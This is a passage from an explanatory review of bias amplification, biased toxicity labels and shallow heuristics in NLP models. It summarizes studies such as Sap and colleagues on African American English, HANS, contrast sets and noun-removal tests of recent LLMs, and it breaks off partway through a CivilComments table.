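
Here c counts pictures, and the sum runs over both genders. Amplification is the score in the model's predictions minus the score in its training data. Women were 66% of the people cooking in the training pictures and 84% in the predictions, an amplification of 0.18. Average amplification was 0.05 over all activities and 0.072 over those in which one gender made up at least 70% of the training examples.

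This can happen even if a model has learned the proportions exactly. Suppose 66 of 100 cooks are women and the model can tell the cook's gender in only half of the pictures. In those 50 it correctly labels 33 women and 17 men. In the other 50 it can rely only on the general pattern, so its best guess is always "woman", and it labels 83 of the 100 cooks as women. Always guessing "woman" is right for 66% of the unclear pictures, whereas guessing "woman" only 66% of the time would be right for 0.66² + 0.34², or about 55%. A model that maximizes accuracy will therefore exaggerate the pattern wherever its evidence is weak. A text model that always picks the most probable word can exaggerate patterns for the same reason.

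### When the labels are biased

The labels in the examples so far have been correct, but toxicity labels often depend on who is judging. African American English is a dialect used by many African Americans, though not all, and by some other people. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied two widely used collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labeled. The probability that a tweet was in the dialect correlated with the label "offensive" in one collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the other (0.35).

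They then trained a classifier on the first collection and tested it on tweets held back from the same source:

| Dialect of the tweet | Accuracy | Tweets not labeled offensive that the classifier flagged as offensive |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 94.3% | 46.3% |
| White-aligned English | 87.5% | 9.0% |

The classifier was more accurate on African American English, even though it treated speakers of that dialect worse. Its 94.3% accuracy is consistent with its false alarm rate only if annotators had labeled at least 87% of the dialect's tweets offensive. With a smaller share, the false alarms alone would have pushed accuracy lower. A developer who compared accuracy between the two dialects would have concluded that the classifier worked better for African American English. On a separate collection of tweets, the classifier was 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive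 when its author identified as African American.

The correlation alone does not prove that the annotators were at fault. The people who assembled the first collection had started from a list of 1,000 terms from a database of hate speech, so they may have gathered an unusual sample of the dialect, heavy in words that its speakers use harmlessly among themselves. But Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment on the labeling itself. They asked crowdworkers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone, and scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. For tweets in African American English the average was 0.55. Among workers who had been told the likely dialect, it was 0.44. The text was identical, so the difference must come from what the workers knew or from how they wished to appear. (Sap and colleagues mention that some may have been trying not to seem prejudiced.)

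The problem extends beyond these two collections. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets, and every classifier predicted abuse at substantially higher rates for African American English. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, blame both biased labels and the tendency of models to amplify that bias.

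Annotators also disagree with one another. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) examined how toxicity ratings relate to annotators' beliefs. As *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarizes the result, annotators who expressed more racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black language as less toxic and African American English as more toxic. Perspective's scores for anti-Black language matched these annotators' ratings better than the others'. A dataset that keeps only the majority label hides such disagreements, and a model trained on it learns the majority's view.

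### Which source matters most?

Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, compared several sources of bias in toxicity detection by trying to remove them. They fine-tuned three pretrained networks on reader comments and measured how much error rates differed between comments about marginalized groups and those about other groups. In one version, they removed stereotypes that the networks had learned in pretraining. In another, they evened out the share of toxic comments between groups. In a third, they targeted what they call overamplification by copying comments and swapping the group words, so that every group appeared in the same contexts.

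By the researchers' count, swapping worked best, improving every measure of fairness in seven of nine combinations of model and attribute (gender, race or religion). Evening out the toxic shares did so in two combinations. Removing stereotypes from pretraining mostly did not help.

Elsafoury and colleagues conclude that overamplification matters most, but their experiment does not isolate it. They measured it as the difference in the number of training comments about each group, which is not the exaggeration that Zhao and colleagues found in image labels. Swapping group words evens out these numbers, but it also gives every group the same share of toxic comments, so it removes two suspected causes at once. They made their test comments by the same kind of swapping, which favors a network trained on such comments. Their correlations also cannot show which cause matters more, since each uses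 only three attributes. In one network, the correlation with the gap in false alarms was 0.988 for overamplification and 0.984 for unequal toxic shares.

The results suggest that the fine-tuning data mattered more than pretraining, provided that the researchers removed the pretraining stereotypes thoroughly, which they doubt. They could not test for biased labels because they had no information about the annotators. Given Sap and colleagues' results, biased labels may matter as much as any other source of bias.

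### What post-training leaves in place

Post-training could also introduce or remove a bias. Developers use it to teach large language models not to endorse stereotypes, and on direct questions this often works. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 questions about social groups without giving it the information needed to answer. It correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

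They then used an indirect test. The prompt lists some words and asks the model to write one of two group names after each. Let a and b be the group names, let Xa and Xb be the words that stereotypes link to each, and let N(a, Xa) be the number of words from Xa that the model pairs with a. The score is

bias = N(a, Xa) / [N(a, Xa) + N(a, Xb)] + N(b, Xb) / [N(b, Xa) + N(b, Xb)] − 1

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no stereotyped pattern. In one trial, GPT-4 assigned 14 school subjects to "girl" or "boy". Five of the seven subjects it gave to "girl" were in the arts and humanities, and five of the seven it gave to "boy" were in science, engineering or mathematics, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43. In another trial, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", which gives a score of 1.

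Bai and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 and found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. They also asked the models to decide between two people, such as which of Julia and Ben should lead a workshop on management and which should lead one on weddings. GPT-4 tended to give management to Ben. Each additional point of association bias multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. But the researchers had matched the decisions to the word lists used to measure associations, so the link might be weaker for decisions that resemble the lists less.

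Even a weak association can produce a score of 1. The test requires a choice for every word, so a model with a slight but consistent preference could produce the same list as a model with an overwhelming one. The same effect turned a minority of female managers into none. It is also consistent with another of Bai and colleagues' results, that GPT-4's decisions were less biased when it considered one person at a time and could answer yes or no.

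The study did not compare the same models before and after post-training, so it does not show how post-training changed the associations. The larger models tended to have higher association scores, and Bai and colleagues speculate that post-training may have erased more from the small ones. They also speculate that it may make comparisons between people more biased, since developers often train models on human judgments of which of two answers is better. Lin and Li (2025), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, likewise describe a shift from open bias to subtler forms that ordinary safeguards miss.

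Newer models still produce stereotypes when they write freely. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and Xiao, 2026) collected more than 650,000 stories in 10 languages from 23 recent models and looked for traits that the main characters had more often than expected. Every model produced harmful stereotypes, whatever its size or ability. They included models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI (LeMagIT, *Tous les grands modèles d'IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables »*, 2026). Different companies' models largely shared the same stereotypes, but the language of the prompt strongly affected which ones appeared. This suggests that the text people write in each language is a common source, though the companies may also use similar post-training methods.

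### Is the cause the same as for other shortcuts?

When group membership is a cue that fits the training data, a social bias arises in the same way as any other shortcut. A coreference resolver can link "she" to the nurse from those two words alone, whereas the intended rule requires understanding what happened. Sentences that go against the stereotype are rare in training, as negated entailments are in MultiNLI, and the fault is hard to see in ordinary documents. Rudinger and colleagues add that a combination of job and pronoun can look especially informative when the job is rare in the data, because the few examples may all agree. The resolver then becomes overconfident, and the error shows up when it is used on text from a new source.

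Biased labels cause a fault that worst-group accuracy can't reveal, unlike a model's reliance on negation in NLI, where the labels of the exceptions are still correct. If annotators wrongly label 40 of 100 harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, a classifier that correctly accepts all 100 scores 60%, while one that copies the annotators scores 100%. The second classifier also scores 100% on any group of these tweets, because the labels used for grading contain the same mistakes.

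When the bias is in the labels, better learning makes the problem worse, because developers train the model to reproduce those labels. More examples from the same annotators would bring the model closer to their judgment. Even testing in a new domain may miss the bias if people with similar views label the new data. Finding it requires different labels, for example from people who know the dialect.

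A group difference can also be statistically accurate and still be unjust to act on. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search for computer science students at a university, where John and Mary have web pages that are identical except for their names. If the search engine's word vectors associate computer science with men, it can rank John's page above Mary's. If most computer science students are men, the association would hold at other universities too, so a test for correlations that fail in new domains would not flag it. Ranking Mary lower would still be unjust, because her page describes the same qualifications.

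Ambiguous pronouns raise the same issue. Lin and Li give the example "The boss called the employee because she got lost." Either person could be the one who got lost. If most bosses are men, a model that picks the employee would be right more often than one that guesses at random, but it would be presenting a statistic about jobs as a fact about this person. *Different Bias Under Different Criteria* (2024) therefore lets language models answer "unknown" for ambiguous WinoBias sentences.

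Caliskan-Islam and colleagues draw a general conclusion from such cases. They use "bias" for any regularity that a model learns and "prejudice" for the harmful ones, and argue that only the consequences distinguish the two, so no algorithm can remove prejudice without someone who knows the society in question. The argument is convincing for accurate associations, since nothing in the data marks them as harmful. It is weaker for the rest. The news text that made 95% of managers male was wrong about managers, and employment statistics are enough to show it. (The journal version, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, dropped the word "necessarily" from the title.)

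### Do stereotypes predict worse service?

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* that association bias, meaning differences in how a model represents words for groups, is independent of empirical fairness, meaning equal performance for users from different groups. If they are right, a model with strong stereotypes about a group is not necessarily less accurate for members of that group, and developers cannot measure one problem to infer the other.

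In one thought experiment, the people of a country live in the north, east, south and west, and each region's people use the name of one other region as an insult. Southerners use "northern" this way, and northerners never use the word. A sentiment classifier learns that "northern" is negative, which is a bias against northerners. If a developer removes this association, the classifier gets no better at understanding northerners, because they don't use the word, and gets worse at understanding southerners, for whom it makes up a quarter of the words they use to express sentiment. Correcting how a model represents a group helps that group's members only if they use the affected words more often than other people do, or in a different way.

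Cabello and colleagues used three methods to measure how strongly 13 pretrained language models associated "he" and "she" with 60 occupations. To measure fairness, they gave each model sentences with a missing word and compared how often its top prediction matched women's choices and men's choices. They found no consistent relationship between association and fairness. The smaller version of RoBERTa was among the most biased models by one association measure, yet had one of the smallest gaps between women and men. The three association measures also often gave conflicting results.

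This experiment is weaker evidence than the thought experiment. It covers only English and two genders, and the researchers report whether each correlation was positive or negative, but not its strength. The gaps between women and men were at most about 1.6 percentage points, so noise could have hidden a real link. Elsafoury and colleagues found a different result for toxicity detection. On test data balanced between groups, networks that scored higher on one stereotype measure consistently had larger gaps in their errors. But a second measure showed the opposite relationship, a third showed no clear pattern, and there were only three networks to compare.

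The two studies also differ in that Elsafoury and colleagues compare errors on comments *about* different groups, while Cabello and colleagues compare performance on language *from* different groups. A stereotype about a group could plausibly affect how a model treats comments that mention it, even if the model understands language from the group's members as well as anyone else's. This is consistent with Bai and colleagues' finding that associations predicted decisions about people when the decisions closely matched the associations. A low stereotype score is therefore poor evidence that a speech recognizer or toxicity filter works equally well for everyone, and a developer who needs to know that has to test the system on language from each group.

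Cabello and colleagues allow one exception, which is that members of some groups have reclaimed slurs and use them differently from outsiders. The researchers consider slurs too rare to explain the widespread gaps in performance between groups. But slurs are among the strongest cues in toxicity detection, and Sap and colleagues found that reclaimed words contributed to harmless tweets being flagged.

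## How are shallow heuristics detected, and do current models still use them?

Researchers have to change the test to find out whether a model relies on cues that its ordinary test set shares with the training data. They can hide the part of the input needed to do the task, write sentences on which a suspected heuristic gives the wrong answer, or edit test examples slightly so that the right answer changes. They have also begun to automate the search for cues.

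### Hiding part of the input

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, are related, so a model that reads only the hypothesis shouldn't be able to do it. Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifiers labeled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI correctly, while always choosing the most common label gets about 35%.

These scores show that the datasets contain cues, but a model that reads both sentences might still ignore them. To check, Gururangan and colleagues called a test example easy if the hypothesis-only classifier got it right and hard if it didn't. They then tested three strong networks of the time that read both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. So the networks probably did rely on the cues. They had also learned something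 about how the sentences relate, since they did far better than chance on the hard examples, where the cues didn't help. Mislabeled examples may explain part of the gap, because they are likely to end up in the hard group.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested hypothesis-only models on ten datasets and did better than always guessing the most common label on six. On one dataset, which asks about the participants in an event, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, while the best published system with access to both sentences had scored 80.6%. A typical hypothesis in that dataset is "The judge was aware of the dismissing", which a reader can guess is true without seeing the premise. Poliak and colleagues accept that such a guess may draw on real knowledge of the world. The score alone doesn't show whether a model is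 using that knowledge or the habits of crowdworkers.

A hypothesis-only score also means little without the score of a model that reads both the premise and the hypothesis. ANLI is an NLI dataset whose writers tried to fool a model. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports that a RoBERTa network trained on ANLI scored 42.6% on the dataset's second round from the hypotheses alone. That is low, but the same kind of network scored only 43.3% with both sentences.

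Researchers still use such checks when they build datasets. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) includes a hypothesis-only test of a new Hebrew NLI collection. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a benchmark on Southeast Asian culture, tests a rule based only on how many words the two sentences share. The rule's F1 score was 57% on the unfiltered examples, and filtering reduced it to 54% on the normal version of the benchmark and 40% on the hard version.

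### Sentences on which the heuristic fails

Hiding the premise cannot reveal a cue that depends on both sentences, such as shared words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models treat word overlap as a sign of entailment. In the MultiNLI training data, they found 2,158 examples that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. About half of the contradicting examples have a negation word only in the premise, so a model could handle them with one more shallow rule.

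The HANS test contains 30,000 sentence pairs and covers three heuristics, each of which gives the wrong answer on half of its pairs. The table shows BERT's accuracy on HANS after fine-tuning on MultiNLI. Each heuristic after the first is a narrower version of the one above it in the table.

| The model answers "entailment" if the hypothesis... | Example where this is wrong | BERT where the heuristic is right | BERT where it is wrong |
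|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor." "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| is an unbroken stretch of the premise (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced." "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

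BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set but averaged about 55% over the six HANS scores. The individual scores show that it answered "entailment" almost every time on HANS rather than guessing, although its average was close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers (entailment or not). It was never right when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise.

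The sentences are odd, so McCoy and colleagues also tested people. Crowdworkers averaged 76% accuracy and linguists 97%. The crowdworkers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so they found the sentences hard but did not follow the heuristics.

After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS. BERT could evidently learn the distinction, but MultiNLI had provided too little training signal for it. When the researchers withheld some sentence types from the added pairs, however, BERT didn't always generalize to them. It scored 0% on passive sentences that do entail the hypothesis, possibly because all the passives in the added pairs were non-entailments and BERT had learned a new shallow rule from them.

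### Small edits that change the answer

HANS tests heuristics that someone has already thought of, but a *contrast set* can expose a heuristic that nobody has identified in advance. It consists of a test example and a few slightly edited versions, most of which have a different right answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, made such sets for ten datasets, usually with help from the datasets' creators. They turned one film review from negative to positive by changing a "promising" premise to a "perfect" one, "copious" gags to "hilarious" ones, and a few other phrases. The film, the topic and most of the words stayed the same, so a model that relies on any of those will repeat its old answer.

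In the counterfactual pairs that researchers use to test for social bias, by contrast, the answer should stay the same.

The main measure is *consistency*, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right. It can reveal heuristics that are hard to detect from accuracy alone. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" describes "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes "demanded". A program that always attaches the phrase to "talks" gets half of these sentences right, but its consistency is zero. Gardner and colleagues tested one of the best parsers of the time on 150 such pairs, and its consistency was 17.3%.

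BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8% on the original test set to 84.2% on the edited reviews, while people's accuracy hardly changed (94.3% and 93.9%). The largest drop, from 79.9 to 54.2, was on a reading test that involves arithmetic. Some of the edited examples were harder for people too. On a dataset about who or what a phrase refers to, the model lost 15 points and people lost seven.

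Contrast sets are fairly quick to write, since an expert can usually produce about 1,000 examples in a week or so. But Gardner and colleagues note that a model can pass and still have a fault, because nobody can test every possible edit. A failure also doesn't show which cue the model relied on.

### Searching for cues automatically

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) try to find cues without relying on people to suspect them first, and then check whether a model uses them. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code, such as a test for whether the premise and hypothesis share more than two words. The system runs this code on the whole sample and keeps the patterns that are linked to a label in two separate parts of the data.

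The language model proposed 625 patterns from 5,000 MultiNLI examples. The system removed duplicates and faulty code, which left 172 patterns, and kept the ten with the highest scores. One of the ten was a negation word in the hypothesis. The odds of contradiction were 2.86 times as high with such a word as without one. Contradictions made up 53% of the pairs with a negation word, which implies that they made up about 28% of the rest.

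A correlation between a pattern and a label in the data doesn't prove that a trained model relies on the pattern, so the next step is to test whether removing the pattern changes the model's predictions. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and a second language model checks the edits. For instance, the first model could rewrite "The actor never paid the doctor" as "The actor left the doctor unpaid". If the classifier then gives "contradiction" a clearly lower probability, it was using the word "never".

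By this check, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Removing the overlap of more than two words lowered the probability of entailment by 15 percentage points, and removing negation lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.9 points. Three of the contradiction patterns had no effect on RoBERTa. After the same ordinary fine-tuning on the same labeled data, RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS and BERT scored 52.4%, so the difference must come from pretraining or from the network itself.

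The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, pairs a word such as "always" in the premise with one such as "never" in the hypothesis. It failed the check in both networks, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as a sign that a model need not use a strong correlation. That is true in general, but this pattern is weak evidence for it. Removing the pattern still lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, about as much as removing negation did. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to be conclusive.

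In two sets of film reviews, the search found words such as "superb" and "stupid" that predict the sentiment label very well. The system had enough examples to test 13 of these patterns on BERT. None met the test for a shortcut, because BERT's answer stayed the same when an edit removed the word but kept the opinion. BERT seems to have learned to recognize the opinion rather than any particular word for it, although Ravuru and Srivastava ran this test on only one network.

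In an audit of 100 edits, six had changed the right answer. Errors at that rate could lower an average probability by up to six percentage points even if the model didn't rely on the cue, and the smallest effects in BERT were just under seven points. However, RoBERTa responded much less to the same patterns, which suggests that bad edits are not the main explanation. The system also often removes several patterns at once, so the effect of each one alone may be smaller than reported.

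On Civil Comments, the search found social cues without identity labels. Six of its ten patterns contained words for groups, such as religious or racial terms, and removing them lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by more than 40 points. But the largest effect came from insults such as "idiot", which many people would consider fair evidence of toxicity. Someone still has to judge which cues are faults, as with Gardner and colleagues' statistic for single words.

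A search can also miss the best-known cues. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), an automatic search of MultiNLI confirmed patterns of style and complexity, along with the word "because" as a sign of neutral pairs. It didn't confirm overlap or negation in any of five runs. Overlap was never a candidate, because the search couldn't represent the relation between the two sentences. UNMASK can represent that relation, but it can only express cues as code, so it will miss cues such as topic or tone. Its proposals for MultiNLI may also partly repeat published findings, since language models were probably trained on papers about that dataset.

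### GPT-4 and its contemporaries

Large language models can do NLI without fine-tuning on labeled examples full of cues, so they might not rely on shallow heuristics. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on the Shortcut Suite, which combines parts of HANS with altered examples from MultiNLI.

GPT-4 scored 85.6% on ordinary MultiNLI examples. On HANS sentences where the heuristics give the wrong answer, it scored 100% for overlap, 73.5% for subsequences and 80% for constituents, far better than BERT. But it scored about 96% where the heuristics give the right answer, so it still leaned toward "entailment" on subsequences and constituents. A 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 0.8% on the misleading constituent sentences, worse than BERT.

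Another test added an irrelevant truth such as "and green is not red" to each hypothesis. This doesn't change the right answer, but GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. Some of the drop probably comes from the strangeness of the text, because adding phrases without negation, such as "and red is red", five times also lowered accuracy, to 67.4%. But GPT-4 also answered "contradiction" more often on the hypotheses with "not", as a model that uses negation as a cue would.

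Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models rely on shortcuts more unless they reason in writing. Their results support this when the prompt contains three worked examples from MultiNLI. With those examples, the smallest Llama 2 scored between 33% and 75% on the three kinds of misleading HANS sentence (overlap, subsequence and constituent), and the largest scored below 4% on all of them. Without examples, the largest model did better than the smallest on all three, but by less than a point on overlap. The larger model may have picked up a misleading pattern from the examples more readily. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score on misleading constituents from 80% to 94% but lowered it on subsequences from 73.5% to 61.3%.

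### Taking out the nouns

The most detailed evidence for newer models comes from *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026), which tested eight language models and several fine-tuned networks on texts with whole classes of words removed. Without its nouns, "The doctor was paid by the actor" becomes "The was paid by the", and "The actor never paid the doctor" becomes "The never paid the". Human readers find many such pairs difficult or impossible to label, but a model can still answer "contradiction" if it treats the remaining "never" as a cue.

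The models differ in how well they do on normal text, so the researchers measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = 100 · (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is the score on normal text, s_pert is the score on the altered text, and c is the score from guessing, which is one third for NLI. An R of 100 means the alteration did not lower the model's score, and an R of 0 means the model does no better than chance. RoBERTa scored 87.8% on MultiNLI and had an R of 72 without nouns. Its advantage over guessing was 87.8 − 33.3 = 54.5 points, and 72% of that is about 39.2. Adding back the 33.3 gives a score of about 72.5% without nouns.

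Raw accuracy can make R misleading. When the nouns are missing, a language model may give mostly one answer even though it can still partly tell the examples apart. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MultiNLI pairs without nouns, compared with 52% of the normal pairs. The researchers corrected for this with *centered accuracy*. For each pair, they subtracted each answer's average score over all pairs from the score the model gave it, then picked the answer with the highest result.

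For example, suppose a model's average scores are −0.2 for neutral, −2.0 for entailment and −2.5 for contradiction, and its scores for one pair are −0.4, −1.3 and −2.6. Its raw answer is neutral, which has the highest score. Subtracting the averages gives centered scores of −0.2, 0.7 and −0.1, so its centered answer is entailment, which scored well above its average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 22% of its advantage over guessing by raw accuracy and 49% by centered accuracy. Centered accuracy is a better measure of what the model could still detect, but raw accuracy reflects the answers users see.

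The table gives R without nouns. The last two columns are for new sentence pairs that the researchers created for the study.

| Model | MultiNLI | ANLI | New pairs in MultiNLI's style | New pairs without the usual cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72 | 24 | not tested | not tested |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 |
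| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 |

The models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their advantage on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. The 36% is probably too low, because Mistral Large 3's answer scores aren't available and its figure is based on raw accuracy instead. Size made little difference. The larger of the two OLMo models, which were trained on the same data, kept almost the same share on MultiNLI as the smaller one. Only Grok 4.7 kept about as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI, but its figures are raw accuracies on 400 pairs per dataset.

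### Memory or cues?

MultiNLI is old and widely copied, so its test examples might have been in the models' pretraining data, and the models might have recognized them even without nouns. To look for signs of this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis prompted Qwen to fill in a missing word, measured the probability the models assigned to the rarest words in each example, and searched for exact 13-word sequences in the public pretraining data of OLMo 2, a predecessor of OLMo 3.

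In the word-filling test, Qwen recovered between 23% and 35% of the missing words when the researchers removed only words that didn't appear in the other sentence of the pair. The rate was similar for MultiNLI and ANLI. Before that restriction, Qwen had recovered 43% to 70% in most datasets, but it was often copying the word from the other sentence. The search found the premises of 21% of MultiNLI examples and about 72% of those in ANLI's first two rounds, which come from Wikipedia. If the models succeeded because they had read the text, they should have done better on ANLI.

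The researchers also compared examples whose premises were in the pretraining data with examples whose premises were not. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, when about four would be expected to by chance. But the search would miss a reworded copy of the benchmark, and nobody outside the companies could run it for most of the other models.

The new pairs avoid this problem because none of the tested models could have memorized them. The researchers took premises from Wikipedia pages written after September 1, 2026, and had two other language models write the hypotheses. For 168 pairs, these models followed MultiNLI's instructions and examples. For another 148, they had to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. A further 52 pairs came from successive versions of Wikipedia articles, for a total of 368. All eight tested models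 still kept more of their advantage on the pairs in MultiNLI's style.

The pattern reversed when the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removed adjectives, adverbs, and function words such as "not" and "never". The seven models tested this way kept 42% to 59% of their advantage on the pairs in MultiNLI's style and 62% to 74% on the pairs without cues.

The reversal would be expected if the models used function words as cues. However, the hypotheses without cues were also longer and may have depended more on their nouns and verbs. This could also explain the reversal, because removing nouns would then lower performance on them more, and keeping only nouns and verbs would lower it less. A comparison within the MultiNLI-style pairs is therefore important. When nouns were removed from these pairs, those that a hypothesis-only classifier could solve lost 11 to 28 points less than the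 others, a statistically reliable difference for seven of the eight models.

The new pairs may also exaggerate the effect. The hypothesis-only classifier scored 65.5% on the imitations, compared with 54.3% on MultiNLI, so their cues were even stronger than the original ones. Most pairs had only one volunteer to check them, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The researchers also used only one prompt per task, and different wording could change the scores.

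A high R doesn't always come from cues. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions paired with passages of evidence, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used 1,519 that have a yes-or-no answer. When they removed the evidence, five models kept 64% to 89% of their advantage over guessing, compared with 26% to 51% on MultiNLI without the premises. (They used a measure here that doesn't depend on a model's tendency to answer yes.) A simple classifier given only the questions did no better than always choosing the more common answer, which suggests that the questions contained no obvious cues. The most likely explanation is that the models had already learned the biology.

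### Using a cue when the meaning is available

A model that guesses from the word "never" when the nouns are missing may not rely on that word when it can read the whole sentence. With the full text, the eight models scored between 93% and 98% on the new pairs without cues, so they can clearly do the inference. Their results without nouns are as much evidence about MultiNLI as about the models, because if a model can partly solve a benchmark from fragments, we can't tell from its score whether it used the fragments or the meaning.

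HANS and the Shortcut Suite provide a sharper test, using examples in which the cue and the meaning point to different answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did not run such a test, and their study includes no Claude or Gemini model. Outside NLI, the failures that Murray and colleagues report, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 rejecting a correct sum, suggest that recent models can still follow a cue that conflicts with the plain content of a prompt.

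Accuracy on easy and hard examples allows a rough comparison between 2018 and now. On complete MultiNLI pairs, OLMo 3 32B scored 93.6% where a hypothesis-only classifier was right (the easy pairs) and 87.4% where it was wrong (the hard pairs). The best network in Gururangan and colleagues' 2018 test scored 87.6% and 64.1%. The gap has shrunk from 23.5 points to 6.2, though the two studies used different hypothesis-only classifiers of about equal accuracy. OLMo's error rate is still about twice as high on the hard pairs as on the easy ones. Some of those errors may be due to mistakes in MultiNLI's labels, which would count against even a model that understood every sentence.

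## What happens to a learned cue when the domain changes?

A shallow heuristic keeps working in a new domain as long as its cue still predicts the same answer there. This can hold even when the new texts look quite different, and it can fail within a single website if the mix of commenters changes.

### Three kinds of change

A domain shift can bring new kinds of text, new proportions of labels or groups, or a new link between text and label. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, defines these shifts by which part of the joint distribution of texts x and labels y changes. In a *covariate shift*, such as when a model trained on news articles is used on social media, p(x) changes, but each text keeps its correct label, so p(y | x) stays the same. In a *label shift*, p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. For example, toxic comments may become rarer while the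 way people write toxic and harmless comments stays the same. In a *subpopulation shift*, the data is a mixture of groups and only their proportions change. In a *concept shift*, the same text gets a different label, so p(y | x) changes.

New kinds of text don't necessarily expose a heuristic. Part of MultiNLI's test data comes from genres that are missing from its training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The models scored 83.4% to 84.4% on the familiar genres and 83.8% to 84.7% on the new ones, yet many did badly on HANS, the test made of sentences on which common heuristics fail. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for all the genres in the same way, so negation probably signaled contradiction in the new genres too.

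New proportions can break a heuristic even if nobody writes differently. A toxicity classifier that flags every mention of a group, like the one in the earlier two-forum example, can fail this way. Suppose that on two forums, 30% of toxic comments and 5% of harmless ones mention the group. By Bayes' rule, the share of mentions that are toxic is

p(toxic | mention) = p(mention | toxic) · p(toxic) / p(mention)

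A cue might appear in 30% of toxic comments and 5% of non-toxic comments on each of two forums. If 40% of all comments on one forum are toxic, then 80% of its comments containing the cue are toxic (0.12 / 0.15). If only 2% of comments on the other forum are toxic, that share is about 11% (0.006 / 0.055).

In a subpopulation shift, a model's accuracy within each group stays the same, and its average accuracy becomes

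Σ β(g) · accuracy(g)

where β(g) is the share of group g in the new domain. The average can therefore never fall below the worst-group accuracy, which makes that measure a forecast of how bad such a shift could get.

Concept shift causes errors even in a model that understands the text perfectly. Michel gives the example of reclaimed slurs, where the right label depends on who is speaking but the classifier receives only the text. Failure after such a change is therefore not evidence that the model was using a shallow heuristic.

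### CivilComments

The version of Civil Comments in *WILDS* is the best-known benchmark for subpopulation shift in text. It has 450,000 comments on online articles, each judged for toxicity by at least ten crowdworkers. The training and test comments come from different articles on the same platform, so the kind of text hardly changes. The benchmark measures a model's accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, which cover eight identities and can overlap. After ordinary fine-tuning, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, classified 92.2% of all test comments correctly but only 56.0% of those in its worst group.

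This 36-point gap reflects more than bias against groups. The model was generally worse at recognizing toxic comments, which are a minority of the data, and scored 57.4% on toxic comments that mention "other religions" (those besides Christianity and Islam). To remove this imbalance, the researchers trained another version to keep its losses on toxic and harmless comments about equal. The table shows that version's accuracy for each identity and the share of comments that are toxic, calculated from the benchmark's group sizes.

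| Identity mentioned | Share of comments that are toxic | Accuracy on harmless comments | Accuracy on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 32% | 72.2% | 79.6% |
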